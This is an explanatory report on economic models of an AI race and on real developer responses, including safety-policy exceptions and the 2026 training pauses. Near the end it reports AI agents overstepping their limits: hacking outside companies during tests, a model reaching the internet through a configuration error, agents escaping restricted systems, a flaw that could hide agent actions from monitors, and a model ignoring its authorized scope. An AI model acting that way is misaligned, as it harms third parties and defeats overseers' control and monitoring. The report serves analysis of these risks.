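If all three labs took one month longer than they do at racing speed, their cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, would fall by 0.083. This would raise their chance of survival from 25 to about 27 percent. Gan calls this reduction in hazard the value of a month and writes it as 8.3 percent. If the labs acted together, a month's delay would lower the present value of their payoff by only 0.25 percent, the monthly discount rate, so they would keep slowing down until another month was worth no more than that.

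A lab that decides alone gains more from speed. Arriving a month earlier is worth the same 0.25 percent because the money comes sooner, but it also raises the lab's chance of winning the prize from 33.3 to 35 percent, which adds 2.5 percent to the value of its stake. Speed is therefore worth 2.75 percent a month. If the lab slows down alone, only its own system becomes safer, which achieves a third of what all three labs could achieve together. So the lab will wait only if the safety gained from a month's delay by all three would be worth at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

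Gan divides this 8.3 percent into the following parts:

- 0.25 percent comes from discounting.
- 0.50 percent comes from the hazard externality, because each lab ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two.
- 7.5 percent comes from the contest for the prize.

Discounting and the externality together explain only 0.75 percent. But the externality here includes only the other labs' losses, so society might not choose even the common rule's pace.

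### How much the contest really explains

The 7.5 percent attributed to the contest is partly a residual, because Gan didn't measure how much a head start is worth in the AI market. Gan instead assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, and sets the contest's sensitivity at the level that would make them do so. If labs actually hurry for another reason, such as impatient investors or a belief that their own system is safe, the model still counts that haste as an effect of the contest. Gan acknowledges that the assumed speed largely determines this share.

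The split also depends on which cause one removes first. The table shows how much a month's delay must be worth for a lab to wait, and the resulting probability of catastrophe.

| | Each lab counts a third of the danger its research adds | Each lab counts all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed helps win the prize | 8.3% a month, 75% risk | 2.75% a month, 33% risk |
| Speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% a month, 12% risk | 0.25% a month, 6% risk |

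Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the 69-point gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

How much of the problem is attributed to each cause depends on the order in which the causes are added, because their effects multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger will wait only if the danger is three times as large, whatever it gains from speed. Labs would put 3.1 percent of their computing power into capability research with the contest alone, 0.33 percent with the externality alone, and 50 percent with both. It is therefore misleading to say that the contest alone causes nine tenths of the problem.

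The 75 percent risk is also an input. Gan took it and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and both figures are judgments. If racing carries a 25 percent risk instead, a month is worth only 1.7 percent at racing speed. Removing the contest then closes 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second, for an average of 44 percent. If the risk is below about 12 percent, discounting and the externality are enough to make labs race at the assumed speed without any contest.

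Labs respond to the level of catastrophic risk they believe in. Some AI leaders have put it at 10 to 25 percent, but that isn't an estimate for an all-out race, so it may understate the risk they would expect from one. If labs do think the risk is that low, competition explains much less of their speed than the headline result suggests.

Gan also assumes that extra time makes AI safer. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule wouldn't slow development. If the critical period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value for the contest's sensitivity produces the assumed race. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months, so some fall below that threshold.

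The paper is a November 2026 draft and has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and reports having checked all its output. Independent replication would be useful, particularly of the simulations. The general argument, that shared danger makes every reward for speed more powerful, depends much less on the exact percentages, which for now illustrate one scenario.

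Competition can also undo some of the benefit of safer technology. In Gan's model, if safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs respond by putting 61 percent of their computing power into capability research, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Stafford and colleagues find that this kind of response can make a safety improvement increase the total danger.

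### Whether more rivals make it worse

In Gan's main case, the risk is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that the race gets riskier as more firms join, because in its model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it from safety to speed.

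In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, adding competitors beyond the first two makes each one more careful, provided that nobody values the prize more than their own survival. Players choose how few restraints to put on their technology, and the most reckless player determines the risk for everyone. A player who loosens the restraints bears the full risk of dying, however many others would die too, but a small advantage is less likely to win against many opponents than against one.

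The disagreement is mostly about how the labs' dangers combine. In Gan's main case, each lab is responsible for an equal share of the industry's danger, so each has less reason to slow down when there are more labs. When Gan gives every lab a fixed amount of danger, labs don't necessarily speed up as rivals join, but the total risk still rises as the number of labs grows to five, because there are more places for something to go wrong. Merging two labs is therefore likely to reduce the risk if each is a separate source of danger, but could increase it if the most reckless developer determines the total risk and the merger leaves two evenly matched rivals.

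### What a larger prize changes

In the spending contest, making the prize ten times larger makes spending ten times larger, but the models with a shared catastrophe behave differently. The table compares them at different prize sizes relative to the private loss, L. The column for Armstrong and colleagues uses five teams that know nothing about their capabilities, with μ equal to 2 and enmity equal to V/(V + L). The other columns use three competitors. In Polborn's model, a system twice as powerful as a rival's has eight times the rival's odds of winning, and the column shows the safest outcome that the players could sustain.

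| Prize, V | Spending per firm in the simple contest | Risk, Armstrong and colleagues | Risk, Polborn | Risk, Gan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to L | 0.2 L | 20% | 33% | 49% |
| 3 times L | 0.7 L | 47% | 50% | 75% |
| 9 times L | 2 L | 56% | 60% | 81% |
| No limit | No limit | 60% | 67% | 81% |

The models measure different things, so the percentages shouldn't be compared across a row. In all of them, risk rises quickly at first as the prize grows, then levels off. It levels off because a larger prize doesn't make research more expensive, but it does mean a firm has more to lose from carelessness, since a catastrophe would destroy the prize too. In Gan's model, the labs also run out of computing power to move into research.

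If L is $100 billion, a $1 trillion prize already produces most of the effect, so a developer that expects $1 quadrillion will race about as carefully as one that expects $10 trillion.

The people who run these companies may value the prize less if extra wealth adds little to their wellbeing. If they value winning only a tenth as much as their own survival, the risk in Polborn's model is about 6 percent with three competitors. But if the contest becomes ten times as sensitive to who has the stronger system, the risk rises to 39 percent, even though the prize is unchanged.

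Gan's model shows the same trade-off. When the prize is three times L, halving the sensitivity of the contest lowers the risk from 75 to 49 percent, and so does cutting the prize to L. With a prize of 100 times L, a 97 percent cut lowers the risk only from 81 to 75 percent.

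## Whether a shared catastrophe deters racing

In the contests described so far, a catastrophe destroys the winner's prize along with everyone else's stake, so developers have some reason to be careful. Nuclear deterrence relies on neither side attacking if an attack would ruin both. Even a severe shared catastrophe may not deter AI developers from racing in the same way, because a developer that holds back can still die in a catastrophe that its rival causes.

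### When the disaster cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who are close to deploying a superhuman system. Whoever goes first pays a cost, I. With probability 1 − p the system works and the leader wins the whole prize, V. With probability p there is a catastrophe, which costs each player D (the private loss, called L in earlier sections). The players can therefore expect

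leader: (1 − p)V − pD − I

follower: −pD

A player who is sure the other will deploy has to choose between these two payoffs. Since −pD appears in both, it cancels out, and going first is better if

(1 − p)V − I > 0, or V > I/(1 − p)

However terrible the catastrophe would be, it has no effect on this choice.

Whether the gamble is worth taking at all is a separate matter. If nobody ever deploys, each player gets zero, so the leader gains by deploying only if

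(1 − p)V − pD − I > 0, or V > (I + pD)/(1 − p)

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, deployment costs 1 and a catastrophe costs each player 100. A player will go first if the prize is above 1.25, although the gamble has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 26.25. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". With a prize of 10, the leader expects to lose 13 and the follower 20. Both would rather lead than follow, but both would be better off if neither deployed.

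A worse disaster widens this range. If D is 1,000, the gamble is worth taking only for a prize above 251.25, but the players still deploy at 1.25. In the original example, even a player who waited for a prize of 26.25 would be ignoring the other player's loss. Counting both losses raises the threshold to 51.25, and counting everybody else's would raise it much further.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike survives as long as the other side fears retaliation. Waiting is then worth about zero instead of −pD, so the expected loss from disaster doesn't cancel out when comparing striking with waiting. With the same numbers, a country would strike first only for a prize above 26.25, and this threshold rises as war becomes more destructive.

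Tan doubts that a smaller AI disaster would frighten developers into slowing down, as some people hope, because learning that D is larger than they thought wouldn't change their decision to go first. But a smaller disaster could also convince them that p is larger, and p doesn't cancel out completely, because a system that fails wins nothing. If the players came to believe that the risk was 90 percent, they would go first only for a prize worth more than 10 times the cost of deployment. That would stop a race for a modest prize, but not for one worth hundreds of times the cost.

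### Developers who think they are safer

So far both players have had the same risk of causing a catastrophe. Suppose instead that a developer puts its own risk at p and its rival's at a higher figure, p′. Going first is then better if

(1 − p)V − I + (p′ − p)D > 0

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the harm a developer expects to prevent by deploying before a more careless rival. In the example above, a developer that put its own risk at 20 percent and its rival's at 21 percent would gain a premium of 1, which covers the cost of deployment. If it put its rival's risk at 30 percent, the premium would be 10, and it would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing.

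If a developer thinks its rivals are more dangerous than it is, then the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more eager it is to build superhuman AI first. Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified taking part in the race with some version of this argument. They may be sincere, but when two rivals each think the other is more dangerous, both will hurry even though at least one of them is wrong.

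Tan links this to the unilateralist's curse, a term from a 2016 paper by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. It arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Suppose five developers want only what is best for the world, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one. The chance that at least one makes this mistake and deploys is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may decide the outcome.

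Honest errors of judgment are enough to cause the curse, even without a prize or rivalry, so it would remain if developers gave up all their profits. The saviour premium makes it worse, because the developer that most overrates its own safety also has the strongest reason to go first.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

Tan's players choose only whether to go first. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, firms also choose how to divide their resources between speed and safety, because a researcher who is making a system more capable isn't available to test it. The earlier finding that firms may keep racing when reaching AGI has negative expected value applies once there are enough firms.

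A simpler model of a race shows how such a threshold can arise. Each of n firms puts a share x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the resources put into speed, and the winner's system causes a catastrophe with probability x. The winner gains V if there is no catastrophe; otherwise, every firm loses L.

Suppose one firm moves a tiny amount, d, from safety to speed. Its chance of winning rises by d(n − 1)/(n²x), and turning a loss into a win is worth (1 − x)V. L cancels out of this part, as D does in Tan's model, because the firm faces the same risk whoever wins. But the firm might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its system is now more likely to fail. This costs it d(V + L)/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

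x = (n − 1)V / [(n − 1)V + n(V + L)]

The table gives the results if the prize is three times the private loss.

| Number of firms | Risk of catastrophe | Expected value to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 0.82 L |
| 3 | 33% | 0.33 L |
| 5 | 37.5% | 0 |
| 6 | 38% | −0.08 L |
| 10 | 40% | −0.22 L |

With six or more firms, every firm's expected payoff is negative. Quitting would leave a firm worse off, because the others would carry on. It would still face a risk of catastrophe of about 38 percent but have no chance of the prize, so its expected loss would rise from 0.08 L to 0.38 L.

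In this simple race, the expected value turns negative once the number of firms exceeds 2 + V/L, where V is the prize and L is the private loss. If the prize equals the loss, the expected value is negative with four or more firms. If the prize is ten times the loss, it takes thirteen. A bigger prize makes each firm less careful, but it also makes the race worth entering for more firms. The threshold depends on how well spending on safety works, so it isn't a forecast for the AI industry.

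### If the rival might hold back

Tan assumes that the follower's rival is certain to deploy and that the rival's deployment carries the same risk of catastrophe, so the follower expects to lose pD. Both assumptions are open to question.

Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if this developer holds back, and let p′ again be the risk if it does. Holding back is then worth −qp′D, and going first is better only if

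V > [I + (p − qp′)D] / (1 − p)

The table uses the same cost, disaster and 20 percent risk as before.

| Chance that the rival deploys | Rival's risk | Prize above which a developer goes first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 1.25 |
| 90% | 20% | 3.75 |
| 50% | 20% | 13.75 |
| 100% | 10% | 13.75 |
| 0% | – | 26.25 |

The first row is Tan's result. A 10 percent chance that the rival will also hold back triples the threshold. The fourth row describes a rival that is sure to deploy but takes the time to halve its risk if nobody is racing it. So the disaster cancels out of the comparison between deploying and holding back only if holding back does nothing to make it less likely.

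Tan defends the first assumption by saying that his game starts when the race is already under way, so a player should expect its opponent to keep accelerating. That is plausible if the opponent is days from deploying and can't tell what the player is doing, but less so if both sides have months or years left and can watch each other.

Some developers say they would hold back if their rivals did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. But Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers don't commit either man to a pause, but if they are honest, q is below 100 percent.

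### Two firms that can change speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

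A firm that races develops at full speed, while one that paces itself advances only as fast as safety research does. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

Suppose that full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 10 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 6 percent. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by about 4 percent a year. If both pace themselves to safety research, which advances at half of full speed, profits grow by 2 percent. For simplicity, suppose also that the danger is the same however far development goes beyond the safe level. The outcome then depends on the hazard, the yearly risk of disaster.

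- If the hazard is below 2 percent a year, racing adds more to profits than it costs in danger, even for the two firms together. They can't agree to pace permanently because either would do better by racing.
- Between 2 and 5 percent, both firms prefer pacing, but either outcome can last. A firm that expects its rival to pace will pace, and a firm that expects its rival to race forever will race.
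- Above 5 percent, permanent racing can't last. A firm that is ahead gives up 5 points of profit growth by slowing to half speed, but avoids a larger risk, so it slows down even if its rival never will.

In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, α is the rate at which a firm's progress raises its own profits, and β is the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them. The lower cutoff is for what the firms would choose together, so it includes the harm they do to each other's profits. A firm deciding alone ignores that harm, so its cutoff is higher.

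This differs from Tan's model because restraint can change what happens next. In the middle range, each firm can pace for as long as the other does and race forever if the other ever breaks away. The threat to race is believable because racing is a firm's best reply to a rival that races. A firm that breaks away gains a temporary lead but loses the safe future that both firms prefer.

One developer's willingness to slow down isn't enough to prevent a race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle range, a leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, then resumes full speed when the rival catches up. The leader's payoff is about 1.5 percent lower than if it had raced from the start. That loss is small, but a firm that expected nothing in return would still refuse to slow down.

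Even a high hazard doesn't guarantee that firms behave safely. A leader may race past the safe level and slow down only later. Firms already far above that level may not slow down at all. If they paused, they would lose growth and still be exposed to the danger for years while safety research caught up. In the model, the outlook is therefore best for an industry that starts pacing itself before its systems get ahead of safety research.

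*Racing to Ruin* reaches a similar result for firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by the point where the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone. Competition can still take them further than a single firm would go, because each has more to gain from an improvement when it has a strong rival.

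### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

AI companies usually develop systems internally before releasing them, so a rival sees only the older, public version. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, this delay makes cheating more tempting, because a firm can promise to pace and then race in secret. By the time its rival notices and responds, the firm has a lasting lead.

The table continues the example with profit growth of 10 and 6 percent, assuming the firms discount the future at 5 percent a year. It shows how long new capabilities can stay hidden before the threat of a race no longer deters the firms from cheating.

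| Yearly hazard | Longest delay at which firms still pace |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | None |
| 2.1% | 13 months |
| 2.5% | 5.6 years |
| 3% | 11.8 years |
| Above 5% | Any |

These delays are long because profits, safety and danger all change slowly in the example. If they changed twelve times as fast, 13 months would become about five weeks. An AI company could easily keep a system to itself for that long.

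Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is above the upper cutoff, firms can pace however long the delay. But when capabilities are hidden, a race in which neither firm ever slows down is also possible at every level of hazard. If both firms expect a race, neither can slow down in a way that the other notices in time. So when firms work in secret, a high hazard gives less assurance that they will slow down.

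Firms also need to trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* includes a case where each firm suspects its rival might be the kind that never stops, whatever the danger. With little trust, both firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Better visibility into whether a rival has stopped can at first make firms less likely to stop. If a firm will soon find out whether its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait and stop second. When both firms wait, neither stops. This problem disappears once they can detect a stop quickly enough, so the result is a stronger argument against limited transparency than against transparency in general.

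### Whether states would prefer a moratorium

Governments have more to lose than firms, because a catastrophe would kill their citizens and destroy their investments. But a government may fear that a rival state with a superhuman system would dominate it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

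*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could still lead two states to a moratorium. In the paper's model, each state either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, while pausing carries no risk. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a state that wins safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Each state loses C in a catastrophe.

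A state that would pause if its rival paused may still race if its rival raced, so each state has two thresholds. For two equally capable states, the formulas for these thresholds give the following values.

| Case | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |

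In between, both developers would rather pause together than race together, but each would race if it expected the other to. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, and the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause.

Suppose instead that the states are unequal, the winner takes all, and the stronger state has an 88 percent chance of winning if both behave alike. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the stronger state pauses whatever the other does, because it will probably win anyway. The weaker state races, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

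C is the loss from a catastrophe divided by the value of winning safely, so a larger prize lowers C and makes a pause less likely. Suppose the United States valued its 340 million people at $10 million each, or $3.4 quadrillion in total. With a prize of $50 trillion, C would be 68, and two equal states would both pause. With a prize of $2.7 quadrillion, the highest estimate given earlier, C would be 1.3, and they would race if the winner took everything.

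The model makes a moratorium look more attractive than it would be, because it assumes that a state that pauses can still win. If two equal states both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of a completely safe victory. That describes careful development better than a ban, which would postpone the prize for both. The model also assumes that the race ends when one side wins, although the loser might carry on and cause a catastrophe.

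Roussel and colleagues say that governments see the danger as greater than they once did. They point to the first global AI safety summit, in 2023, the AI safety institutes that followed, and President Biden's 2023 executive order. This evidence is dated, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, but public concern doesn't determine how a government weighs those risks against losing to a rival. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

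In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), as Roussel and colleagues summarize it, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race would increase the danger of both a war between great powers and a loss of control, so restraint by both sides is the only sound strategy. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other will but has difficulty being sure that it will. If superhuman AI would let one state dominate another, the losing state would also have a reason to attack before the race was over.

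RAND's model, by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose that each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Both then race, and each gets 1. But if the danger of an unsafe system lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, a side that expects the other to hold back will hold back too. Tan reports that this change occurs in RAND's model when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. The disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is therefore largely about whether that condition already holds.

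Tan replies that the players in RAND's model choose before the race begins, whereas his are already in it. This difference matters less than it seems, because a state can also slow down during a race. Whether its rival would notice and respond matters more.

### People and language models in a toy race

Experiments could in principle show how people behave in such a race. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran an online experiment with about 340 participants. They told each participant to act as a company competing with one other.

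In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, whatever the opponent did. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, and the players split the points if they tied. But a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was proportional to the player's share of unsafe choices, and if every choice was unsafe it was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

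Over a typical game of nine rounds, two players who always chose the safe option would each earn 59 points. If both always chose the unsafe option, each could expect about 61 points if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent, and 7 if it was 90 percent. Even in the 90 percent group, participants often chose the unsafe option.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. People's attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added a 10 percent group after the first results surprised them. That group behaved differently from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. A figure caption describes more unsafe play in the riskier groups, while the regressions point to less, though their estimates are too imprecise to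 settle the matter.

The clearest pattern was imitation. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. This fits the idea that restraint depends on what a rival does, but doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. In the most detailed analysis, players who were ahead were less likely to choose the unsafe option when both players had just played safely. This result was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. Being ahead did not have this effect when the player had just made an unsafe choice.

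In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared their choices with those of the human participants. The figures are the shares of unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

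People's choices varied much more than those of most individual models. Some participants were cautious throughout and others were reckless, whereas GPT-5-nano played cautiously in almost the same way every time. So a model whose average nearly matches people's, like GPT-5.4-nano, may not be a good substitute for them.

A model may also make plausible choices without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a choice would change the state of the game only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. The seven other models may have understood the game better, but their scores don't measure how safe they are in general.

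Neither experiment shows much about firms. The players had no boards, investors or regulators, and the most they could lose was their earnings from a short game. They also risked only their own payoffs, so the experiments can't test whether a shared disaster deters racing. A better test would let one player's unsafe choices wipe out both players' earnings and vary how quickly they could see each other's choices.

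### Where the size of the prize matters

The two camps can both be right about different stages of a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because breaking away would bring years of dangerous racing. That threat doesn't deter a firm that is one step from winning everything permanently, since its rival would have no chance to respond. Tan expects that reliable monitoring would reduce racing in the early stages but could lead to a sprint at the end, when a player about to lose might deploy an unsafe system. The pessimistic case is therefore strongest if one deployment decides the race, and weakest if a lead brings gradual profits that a rival can still reduce.

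In Tan's model, a larger prize makes players more willing to go first, but it also makes the gamble more worthwhile for them. Suppose a firm faces a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, an investment of $200 billion and a private loss of $100 billion. If it is sure its rival will deploy, it goes first for any prize above $250 billion, but the gamble has a positive expected value only above $275 billion. The suicide region between these two thresholds is very narrow because the firm's private loss is so small.

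Tan's trap is much more dangerous for players with a lot to lose, such as a government that counts its citizens' lives or a founder who would never otherwise accept a 20 percent risk of dying. Such players might refuse the gamble if they were alone but take it because they expect someone else to. For an ordinary shareholder, the small private loss explains most of the recklessness, and the cancellation adds little.

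In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, as in the case of a lone firm, multiplying all profits by ten doesn't change the outcome. The outcome depends on how much faster profits grow when a firm races, and how much of that growth comes at its rival's expense. Suppose a firm's progress raised its own profits at a rate of 100 percent a year and lowered its rival's at a rate of 98 percent. If safety research again advanced at half of full speed, both firms would be better off pacing at any hazard above 1 percent a year, but a race could sustain itself until the hazard reached 50 percent. Each firm's gains would come almost entirely from its rival, so the two would lose very little by slowing down together, but either would lose much more by slowing down alone.

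## What developers and their investors have done

If a huge prize and a small loss to themselves drive developers' decisions, their safety promises are likely to weaken when rivals are close, because keeping a promise could then mean losing the prize. Developers will probably rarely accept delays that hurt them much, and those delays will probably be short. Investors are likely to keep supplying money on the same terms even as the danger of catastrophe grows.

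It would count against the argument if a leading developer paused for longer than its lead over its rivals, or gave up large sales when no accident or regulator had forced it to. It would also count against the argument if investors paid less for shares in developers whose work was more dangerous. A short pause after an accident is weak evidence either way, since most companies would switch off a machine that had just broken into someone else's property.

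### Safety promises with exceptions for rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, sets the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A system that could make existing routes to severe harm easier counts as High and needs adequate safeguards before release. A system that could open up new routes counts as Critical and also needs safeguards during development. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

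OpenAI attached four conditions to adjusting its requirements. It would have to confirm first that the risks had changed, admit the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The condition about overall risk follows the same logic as Tan's model, where a disaster that a rival will risk anyway does not affect a developer's decision. If a rival has already released a system that helps people make weapons, a second one may add little danger. But if every developer had this exception, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. Critics singled out the clause at the time, Fortune (2025) reported.

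Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, and dropped a pledge to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

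A developer with a long lead can pause without losing the prize, so what remained of the pledge applied only when keeping it required little sacrifice. This is what we would expect if the argument is right. But Anthropic's reason is serious. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves only a third of what three labs could achieve together. A developer could therefore write the same exception whether it cared only about preventing a catastrophe or only about the prize.

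### The pauses of 2026

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its report on Anthropic's change "The end of voluntary pauses". By the end of August, both companies had paused some of their work.

They did so after their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had attacked outside computers during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures that followed. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations. Google admitted in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

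| Begun or announced | What stopped | How long | Visible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's training of models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Lost training time |
| August | Anthropic's outside hacking tests and riskier training tasks | Several weeks | Lost testing and training time |
| 20 September | OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Lost training and research time |
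| 28 September | OpenAI's planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Lost sales of a new flagship |
| 30 November | The start of training for Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A later launch, and over 100 more staff moved to safety work |

In August, OpenAI also moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The company had decided that Astra, its next system, might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). The existing framework called for safeguards while developing a Critical system, so OpenAI was partly keeping an earlier promise. Anthropic described its own August pause in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

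OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It then had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems. The agents succeeded, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used, then resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this. OpenAI did make real repairs during the 11 days, but it also had ordinary legal and commercial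 reasons to make them, since it had to tell more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because the company acted before the model reached customers. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, OpenAI researchers had raised concerns, and the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. But customers have little use for an agent that ignores limits on what it may do, so a company selling ordinary software might also hold back a product with this fault.

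Anthropic's November delay fits the argument least well. The company put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, because it first wanted better security and alignment (making AI behave as people intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

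Besides accepting a delay, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay means losing as much progress as a three-month delay would have meant then.

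But the stop was only partial. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that smaller research runs continued and would make up for some of the lost time. Six weeks is also less than the few months that can separate the leading developers, so Anthropic could hope to keep its place.

A delay this short could leave a lab better off. In Gan's model, a month of speed is worth about 2.75 percent of a lab's stake, so six weeks is worth about 4 percent. Suppose a lab faces a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and six weeks of safety work would cut it to 16 percent. Its chance of survival would rise from 80 to 84 percent, a relative gain of 5 percent, which is more than the 4 percent it would lose by waiting. However, Gan assumed the value of a head start, and nobody knows how much six weeks of safety work would reduce the risk.

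*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. Outsiders can't easily check how much, because they don't know what the companies would have sold or discovered in the meantime.

### The call for a slower pace

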